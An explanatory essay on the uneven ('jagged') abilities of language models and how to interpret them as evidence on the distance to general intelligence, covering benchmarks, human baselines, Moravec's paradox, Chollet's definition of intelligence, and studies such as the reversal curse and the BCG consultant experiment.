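# Uneven Abilities of Frontier Language Models as Evidence on the Distance to General Intelligence

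## The observation and the two ways to read it

GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics questions up to research level. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on a test of elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. It scored 92.4% under a rule that gives credit only when a model gets a task and its close variants right every time.

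The mathematics score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. The elementary test comes from *Humanity’s First Exam* by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind. Faisal (2026) names the winner in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Every frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available at a given date, has pairs of results like this one. Researchers call such abilities jagged, but they disagree about what the jaggedness implies about the distance to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do or learn to do the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can.

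### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion. *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes the first stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then works out which parameters contributed to the error and adjusts them slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After training on enough web pages, books and transcripts, the network can continue text fluently and has absorbed much of its content.

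That does not yet make it a useful assistant, so developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. People compare several answers to one request and pick the best. Automatic checks, such as a proof checker or a program's tests, provide what researchers call a verifiable reward. This allows practice on a very large scale, but only on tasks where a machine can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

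Reinforcement learning also lets a company choose which skills to build. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of firms that make practice environments for particular skills, like navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) treats this as a clue to how general the models are, and his argument comes up again below.

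### Benchmarks, baselines and profiles

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Its scores mean little without a human baseline, the score people get on the same tasks, and that baseline is often less reliable than it looks. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick and common-sense questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, from nine participants. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, has a human baseline of 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this means at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved at least part of it. Quite possibly no single person could solve them all.

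A capability profile shows a model's scores on many abilities, each compared with a human baseline. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) measures eight abilities in several AI systems. The systems differed in overall level, but their profiles had much the same shape. They were strong in general knowledge, language and social cognition, and weak in planning actions, working out means to an end and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight).

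People's abilities are uneven too. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) therefore count a model's profile as jagged only to the extent that its highs and lows differ from the human pattern, and they propose an index to measure that difference. Under this definition, a model that trailed people by the same margin at everything would not be jagged.

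### Two explanations of one profile

Researchers mostly agree that the profile is jagged and disagree about what produces it.

On the scattered-gaps reading, frontier models already have broadly general competence, and their failures are separate gaps that further progress will fill. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, judged the models to be about halfway to AGI and expected the rest to require mostly business-as-usual research and engineering. Khoja, who helped write the definition of AGI they used, gave a 50% probability that a model would score at least 95 on its scale by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

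On the non-general reading, the models have a different kind of competence from people, which covers a huge range of tasks that resemble the training material but does not extend to new situations as human competence does. Mitchell observes in The Yale Review that a person's skill at one task often predicts their ability at similar tasks, but that this is not true of these models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same complaint in a November 2025 interview: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

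People can look at the same AI progress and make forecasts that differ by decades. In an earlier debate between two Epoch AI researchers, described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected AI to transform the economy in 10 to 15 years, and Erdil in 30 to 35 or more. They disagreed mainly about how to interpret the unevenness of AI's abilities.

If the readings are to be more than moods, they have to predict different things. Here is roughly what each implies.

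| | Scattered gaps | Non-general competence |
|---|---|---|
| How fast gaps close | Quickly, including gaps nobody is working on | Quickly where developers supply practice and a way to check answers, slowly elsewhere |
| Together or one at a time | One general improvement closes several, and the list gets shorter | One at a time, with new gaps appearing as people try new tasks |
| Training aimed at the gap | Often unnecessary | Nearly always necessary |
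| Unfamiliar tasks | Skill carries over with some loss | Skill drops sharply outside what training covered |

The prediction about whether gaps close together is the weakest of the four. Separate gaps could also close separately on the scattered-gaps reading, which rules out only an endless supply of new ones. A burst of new abilities need not mean that a general competence has improved. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, points out that one weak sub-task can hold back a whole workflow, so fixing it makes many tasks possible at once, and those tasks may have nothing else in common.

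Targeted training is a better place to look for a difference, and Patel focuses on it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that if the models were close to learning as people do, there would be little point in training them on browsers and spreadsheets beforehand, because they could learn to use these on the job. One of his examples is a biologist's task of spotting macrophages, a type of immune cell, on slides. When an AI researcher says that image classification is a textbook problem and easy to train for, Patel answers that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for the way one particular lab prepares its slides, and then another for that lab's next small task.

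The labs' spending on training specific skills is decent evidence about the models of 2025, though weaker than it sounds. A competing company may train a model on a specific skill because the model then acquires it six months sooner, even if general progress would have produced it anyway. The spending shows what the labs think is quickest, which is not quite the same as what is necessary.

### Why one success or one failure says little

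In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (2026), the data journalist Aatish Bhatia built a small example in which every part can be inspected. It uses the 15 puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote a million solved puzzles as strings of symbols, first the scrambled board and then the moves, and trained a small network from scratch to predict the next symbol. This is a small-scale version of the first stage of language-model training. The network solved 99.9% of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 of them it played exactly the same moves as the algorithm used to generate the training data would have. There are over ten trillion boards, so the network cannot have memorised them.

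Bhatia then gave it a board one move from completion. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also lost on a board that was already solved. In both cases it gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%.

The network failed on the one-move board because it had seen almost no easy boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. Someone who saw only its results on the 3,000 random boards would have concluded that it understood the puzzle, while someone who saw only the one-move board would have concluded that it could not play at all. It had learned a method that worked on the kinds of boards its training covered. This case favours the non-general reading of this network, but a frontier model trains on a vastly wider range of material, and the two camps disagree about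 whether that breadth eventually adds up to generality.

Full-size models behave in a related way. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the familiar experience of getting a correct answer to one prompt and a confident error on a nearby one, a pattern that average accuracy conceals. Kelly and colleagues measured this. Their five best models got 96% to 98% of the elementary prompts right on a single try and could solve every group of related prompts given four tries, but they averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently. One wrong answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The results also reflect a selection effect, because the researchers kept a seed task only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it cannot show how common they are.

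Successes can also mislead. Mitchell describes a 2018 finding about a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors tend to photograph malignant lesions beside one.

Conclusions based on a single benchmark also become outdated. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cites models' weakness on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as a reason to think AGI is far off, but GPT-6 Astra scores 98.5% and 95.0% on them. The SimpleBench team has crossed out its statement that people outperform every tested model. Neither reversal shows which reading is right, since scores can rise through general progress or through training aimed at that kind of puzzle.

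### A worked example of updating

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much one observation should count. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a model misreads the colours of letters in neon signs. Before seeing what happens next, an observer gives each reading a probability of 50%. The observer thinks that, without any training aimed at such pictures, the gap would close within a year with probability 0.6 if the scattered-gaps reading is right and 0.15 if the non-general reading is right. A year passes, nobody trains on neon signs, and the gap closes. The probability of the scattered-gaps reading becomes

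$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.15} = 0.8.$$

If the gap had stayed open, the same calculation with 0.4 and 0.85 would give 0.32. Either outcome changes the observer's estimate, but neither comes close to proof.

The calculation above assumes that the observer knows how the model was trained, which outsiders seldom do. If there is an even chance that the developer quietly trained on such pictures, and doing so closes the gap with probability 0.9 on either reading, then a closed gap has probability 0.75 on the scattered-gaps reading (the average of 0.9 and 0.6) and 0.525 on the non-general one (the average of 0.9 and 0.15). The observer's probability for the scattered-gaps reading ends at about 0.59, barely above the starting point, because most of the evidence came from knowing that the gap closed without targeted training.

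Real cases are usually as ambiguous as the murkier version, or more so. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, up from 18.1% for OpenAI's previous flagship. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments. Both readings predict an improvement there, so this result hardly helps distinguish them. The example also allows only two possibilities, but a model could be general in some areas and patchy in others.

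### Three definitions and the trouble with "distance"

How far a given profile is from general intelligence depends on which definition is in use. Three are common.

- An AGI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, so its weakest abilities hold it back. This is the approach of *A Definition of AGI* (2025).
- An AGI learns new skills as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* takes this view, which goes back to the researcher François Chollet.
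- An AGI works largely on its own and does most economically valuable work better than people. This is OpenAI's definition.

Judged by their weakest ability, the late-2026 models are close to general intelligence but have not reached it, because even the best of them still sometimes fails at tasks that most people find easy. How close they are depends on which abilities are included.

GPT-6 Astra has reached human-level learning efficiency, at least on the test built to measure it. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But a child meets fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, and language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times more, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). If that training text counts as part of what a model needs to learn a new skill, the models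 are much further from human efficiency.

Measured by valuable work, the same model still falls well short. Besides its 41.4% on AutomationBench, it passed 62.5% of attempts at the everyday jobs in *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026), the best result of the 12 models tested. Those jobs were drawn from real user requests and placed among messy files and conflicting data. The gap is wider if valuable work includes manual work, because robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index (cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*).

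The word "distance" suggests a single line with the model at one point and a person at another. But a model has a separate score for each ability, and someone has to decide how to combine them into one number. If a hypothetical model is 30 points above people in mathematics and 10 points below them in vision, it is 10 points behind when judged by its worst ability. On a plain average it is 10 points ahead, because the surplus in mathematics outweighs the deficit in vision. *A Definition of AGI* warns of a similar problem in practice, in which models use their strengths to work around their weaknesses, creating a brittle illusion of generality.

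The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that the units are arbitrary (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150) and that only the difference between two models is meaningful. The index is therefore useful for comparing models with each other, but not with a person. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, rejects any single scale, arguing that intelligence has more than one dimension and so "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

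That seems too strong, since a system that beat people at everything would be smarter on any weighting. The comparison is difficult when a system is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, as all current systems are. For these systems, the floor, meaning the level at the worst task, is at least a clear standard, and Morris and colleagues use it to set a model's level of progress towards AGI. But *On Jaggedness* (2026) points out that by the time a very jagged system reaches human level at its worst task, it will be far beyond human level at most of the others.

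## 1988 to 2022: machines with skill but little breadth

Researchers noticed that machine abilities were uneven long before there were language models. The best-known account is in the 1988 book *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

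### Moravec's paradox

The gap between computers' reasoning and their physical skills came as a surprise at the time. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that by 1965 programs could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. The gap remained two decades later. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, while roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces.

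Moravec's explanation is that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution made large parts of the brain very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old, and Moravec thought people are not very good at it. On this account, recognising a cup feels effortless and chess feels hard because the brain is better organised for seeing than for abstract reasoning.

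Moravec also estimated the size of the difference. He calculated that matching a human retina would take about a billion calculations a second, and scaled that up to ten trillion for the whole brain. People are much weaker at arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years computing 707 digits of pi by hand, finishing in 1873, and only the first 527 were correct. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec concluded that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. The whole-brain figure is rough because it extrapolates from one small patch of tissue, but even a thousandfold error would leave the computer far ahead at arithmetic and far behind at perception and movement.

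In a 1997 passage known as "The Great Flood", Moravec pictured human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In his view, computers are universal machines whose potential extends evenly over all of it, so the unevenness is mostly in human ability. If machine ability rose at the same rate everywhere, like floodwater, it would still pass people at arithmetic long before conversation, and its capability profile would look jagged throughout. This is an early version of the scattered-gaps reading, in which the remaining gaps are just areas of high human competence that machines have not reached yet.

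Moravec's paradox is a weaker guide than its fame suggests. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Once those are left out, the remaining tasks are necessarily easy for one and hard for the other. The Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil argues more cautiously in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI.

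Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013. That counts against using a skill's evolutionary age to predict what will stay hard. But the breakthrough came when researchers started training neural networks on graphics chips, which fits another of Moravec's claims rather well. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough to match the brain in the 2020s.

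### Why one skill predicts others in people

If you learn that someone is a chess grandmaster, you can reasonably guess that they would also do well at algebra. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single factor of general intelligence, called *g*, underlies performance on all of them.

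The correlation makes a score on one test informative about the others. Suppose, for illustration, that two tests have a correlation of 0.5 and someone scores two standard deviations above average on one. The best guess for the other is 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above average, which is better than about 84% of people. With a correlation of zero, the best guess would be an average score.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the correlations between test scores. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, trace the controversy to Spearman and Godfrey Thomson. Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise without a general factor if each test draws on many small abilities that overlap. Dhar and colleagues suspect that intelligence is a family of loosely related abilities. Under either explanation, a score on one test predicts a score on another equally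 well, because the prediction depends only on the correlation.

But psychologists measured that correlation in people, and it need not hold for a machine. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A machine may have acquired its skill without that general ability.

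IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the classic example of a skilled but narrow machine. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell had listed the abilities people use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed that a program would need them too. Deep Blue instead searched through enormous numbers of possible continuations, and neither the program nor the knowledge gained in building it was much use beyond similar board games. In a 1998 book, Moravec estimated that chess machines reached champion level with about one-thirtieth of a brain's processing power. They needed less because they did nothing but play chess, while Moravec suggested that even Kasparov can apply his brain to chess with only about one-thirtieth efficiency.

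AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a harder case because it learned much of its skill from practice. Chollet nevertheless put it in the same category, noting that by 2019 neither AlphaGo nor its successor AlphaZero had found a use outside board games. In 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's training method to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, but it had to train a new network because the skill at Go did not carry over.

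OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet argues that engineers can use their intelligence to build a chess program that has none. He is responding to people who sometimes accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by deciding that a task never needed intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. He says this accusation confuses the process of building the program with the program itself.

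### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill in two ways. One is to build in knowledge, as when an engineer works out how to solve a problem and writes the solution as a program. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, but its programmer had worked out how to solve them.

The other way is to supply practice data. A program could store every situation it has met in a video game, along with a good move for each, and in a new situation copy the move from the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data, it could play almost any video game well. But the extra data would not help it cope with a different game, because it would still generalise only by copying the nearest example.

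So measuring skill alone is not enough. Chollet defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where priors are the knowledge a system starts with. The skills have to be at tasks worth doing, and the tasks have to require adaptation. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of

$$w \times \frac{S \times G}{P + E}.$$

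Here *w* is how much we value the task and *S* is the skill the system reaches. The other three terms compare the system with the shortest program that does the task well enough.

- *P*, the priors, is the share of that program's information that the system has before it starts.
- *E*, the experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives in practice, on the same scale. It can exceed 1, because a slow learner has to receive the same lesson many times and each time counts.
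- *G*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing if you have both the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the practice examples perfectly. If what worked in practice also works in the test, *G* is zero.

The full formula also marks down a system that reaches the required skill on only some of its training runs.

For example, three systems could all end up equally good at a new card game. The numbers are invented, and *w* is 1.

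| | *S* | *G* | *P* | *E* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Program with the strategy written in by hand | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A tournament among the three would probably end in a draw. By Chollet's measure, the quick learner is four times as intelligent as the slow one on this task because it needed a quarter of the information. The hand-written program scores zero because it had nothing left to learn.

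Chollet does not regard even human intelligence as general in an absolute sense. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore measures intelligence relative to a chosen range of tasks, and proposes the range that people deal with. A fair comparison between a person and a machine would also require similar starting knowledge and the same target level of skill.

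How a measure treats starting knowledge matters a great deal for language models because they train on so much text. Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together, so it makes little difference which we call that text. The score depends more on how much of the text is relevant to the task. Irrelevant knowledge barely lowers the score, so a model that had trained on the whole web and then quickly learned a new game could still score well, but not if the web already contained a guide to the game.

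Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. As a practical substitute, Chollet created the first of the ARC-AGI series, a set of coloured-grid puzzles with only a few worked examples each. The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the calculation with a count of moves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that substitute tests like these may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

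Dhar and colleagues think evaluators should stop looking for an underlying intelligence and measure generality, which they define as expected performance across a wide and varied set of tasks. If the card game were one of those tasks, all three systems in the table would get the same credit for it. That seems right for someone who already knows which tasks they need done, and Chollet agrees that skill is the proper measure in that case. It is less useful for predicting what a system will do with a task nobody planned for. If AGI includes being able to *learn* new tasks, Chollet's question is hard to avoid.

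### GPT-3

Six months after Chollet's paper, OpenAI published GPT-3. Earlier language systems usually needed thousands of labelled examples and extra training for each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put typically 10 to 100 examples in the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged.

This worked on a surprising range of tasks. GPT-3 translated between languages, correctly answered 71.2% of a set of trivia questions and corrected grammar. Given an invented word such as "Gigamuru" and its definition, it used the word sensibly in a sentence. It also wrote short news articles that readers could tell from human ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had attempted some of the same tasks a year earlier without task-specific training, but performed much worse.

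The weak results were just as striking.

| Task, with examples in the prompt | GPT-3's score |
|---|---|
| Analogy questions from the SAT college entrance exam | 65.2% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 80.2% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | about 25% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | about 9% |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 29.2% |
| Sums such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |
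| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% |
| Recovering a word spelled backwards | 0.4% |

College applicants averaged 57% on the analogies. A person who beat that average could almost certainly add four-digit numbers with a pencil, and would do better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The correlations that let us infer one human ability from another did not help predict the model's abilities.

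GPT-3's arithmetic was not simple memorisation. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation. But the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy closely followed how often the numbers appear in text, so GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321 while failing on ordinary large numbers.

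Part of the trouble was that language models read text in chunks. Large numbers get split unpredictably, so the hundreds digit may sit in a different place each time. The chunks also help explain the trouble with backwards words, since the model never directly sees individual letters. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) tested splitting each number into its units, tens, hundreds and so on as a remedy. After training on numbers in this form, a version of the much smaller GPT-2 learned addition and subtraction, though not multiplication. GPT-3 did worse than before when given the same method through examples in its prompt. A child shown how to line up the columns usually improves, so this is some evidence for the non-general reading, at least of GPT-3.

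Other results favour the scattered-gaps reading. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, while the full model, more than ten times the size, was nearly perfect. Neither was trained specifically on arithmetic. Making the model bigger had closed that gap and several others, so it was natural to expect that an even larger model would add four-digit numbers.

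Brown and colleagues were unsure whether the model learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or just recognised tasks it had met in training. They thought this varied by task. Translation must be learned in training, they argued, but the model seemed to learn to unscramble words from the examples. Its score on one kind of scrambled word rose from 3.7% with no examples to 37.9% with many. They added that it is also unclear how much people learn from scratch.

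GPT-3 reopened the question of how far machines were from general intelligence because it was the first system to be both broad and uneven. The unevenness that Moravec described was spread across separate programs. Deep Blue could only play chess, so nobody had to ask whether its failures elsewhere were gaps in a general ability. People did have to ask this about GPT-3, because it could do dozens of things its developers had not specifically trained it to do. Its failures could be either the unfinished parts of a general competence or signs that it had never had one.

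Brown and colleagues expected that making models bigger while training them only to predict text would eventually reach its limits. They suggested adding images, having models learn goals from people, and using reinforcement learning.

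## 2023 to mid-2025: chatbots that beat experts and fail simple tasks

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, in March 2023. It was good enough for professionals to use at work, so researchers could study its uneven abilities on real jobs as well as on test questions.

### The consultants

The best-known study is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight co-authors first released in September 2023. It describes an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on prompting it.

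About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. This involved 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The others had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

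| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shoe: average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Choice of brand: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |

On the shoe tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 also finished 12.2% more of the work and did it about 25% faster. On the brand task, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than the consultants without AI, averaged over the two AI groups. They still worked faster, and their recommendations scored higher for coherence even though more of them favored the wrong brand.

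Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly a "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it, and even experts in their own field could not easily tell which side a task was on.

The experiment cannot show how common such traps are, because the researchers tested and revised the tasks beforehand until GPT-4 did well on the first kind and badly on the second. They also measured people using an AI, so part of the loss came from consultants trusting an answer they should have checked. The result fits both readings of the unevenness, since a 2023 test gives little evidence about whether the gaps would later close.

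### Karpathy's comparison with children

The phrase "jagged intelligence" came ten months later from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who went on to run Tesla's self-driving work. In a social media post, Karpathy (2024) used it for the strange fact that the best models could solve complex math problems yet get very easy questions wrong. One had just answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Others made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, counted only two of the three r's in "barrier", or could not tell whether two circles overlapped.

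Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied within minutes that they had already called this the "jagged frontier". Karpathy answered that he might have come across their phrase, according to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the term's history.

Karpathy contrasted the models with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. This extends the pattern that Spearman found in test scores to the whole of childhood. It is a simplification, because children can see and grasp objects long before they can reason about them. Still, a teacher can safely assume that a student who does calculus can also count, which was not a safe assumption about a 2024 model.

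Karpathy thought these failures were "not fundamental issues" and that the models mainly lacked cognitive self-knowledge, a grasp of what they can and cannot do. A model that knew it was bad at counting letters could, for example, spell the word out first. He thought developers could fix this with better training after the text-prediction stage.

Other researchers thought the failures went deeper, and five experiments became their main evidence.

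### Facts that work in only one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models can do the same. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented celebrities, whom no model could have read about, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always had the name first and 30 always had the description first, and each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. They then asked questions in both directions, from name to description and from description to name.

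| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one, so it had not learned the reversed facts even partially. Larger models and more data gave the same result, as did adding other facts in both orders, from which the model might have learned that such facts are reversible.

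Berglund and colleagues suggested that this happens because training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B from A, since B comes next in the text, but does not teach it to predict A from B.

"The Reversal Curse" (2023) tested GPT-4 on real people. The model could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it could identify the child only 33% of the time, even though it had supplied those names itself and had ten tries at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out personal information, which weakens this test, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

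Berglund and colleagues considered this a basic failure to generalise beyond the training data. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but the researchers knew of no human effect this stark. If the prompt contains the sentence "A is B", however, the model easily works out that B is A, so the weakness lies in how training stores facts rather than in reasoning about facts in the prompt.

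Later work suggests that the standard training method causes the reversal curse. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a test where Llama scored 0%, and a modified training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of words or word fragments, because most facts appear only rarely. Training on reversed text as well helped a great deal.

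None of this shows whether the frontier models of 2026 still have the problem. Asking one about Mary Lee Pfeiffer would prove little, because the example is now famous and the web states the fact in both directions. A model that reasons at length could also answer correctly despite the weakness, by listing likely celebrities and recalling each one's mother. A fair test would need newly invented facts and the ability to train the model on them, as in the original experiment.

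### Better answers when the answer is ordinary text

Language models are trained by autoregression, which means predicting each word of a text from the ones before it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained this way on Internet text should do better when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text, and better at common tasks than at rare ones of the same difficulty. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found both effects.

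| GPT-4's task | More familiar case | Less familiar case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | 51% when the answer is a likely sentence | 13% when it is unlikely |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% when the answer is a likely sentence | 53% when it is unlikely |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% for the usual version | 23% for a rare version |

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the Internet as a shift of 12, though both are equally easy to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a 13-place shift as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence used a 12-place shift, GPT-4 answered with a plausible but wrong sentence, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," instead of working through the letters.

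GPT-4's arithmetic was also uneven. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop evaluating these models as if they were people and treat them as a distinct type of system, shaped by its own pressures. They chose tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to make mistakes, so their scores do not measure how often it fails in ordinary use. But the comparisons are strong evidence about what its mistakes depend on, because the paired cases require the same steps and differ only in familiarity.

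In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length in writing before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests and found that the gap between common and rare tasks had almost closed. For example, o1 scored 100% at making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at making them from the second letters. The gap came back on harder problems, such as sorting words that all began with the letter *i*. The model's accuracy on the cipher also still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

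This supports the scattered-gaps reading more than it may seem to, because one general change closed several gaps at once. OpenAI built o1 to reason, and nothing suggests that the company trained the model specifically on odd acronyms.

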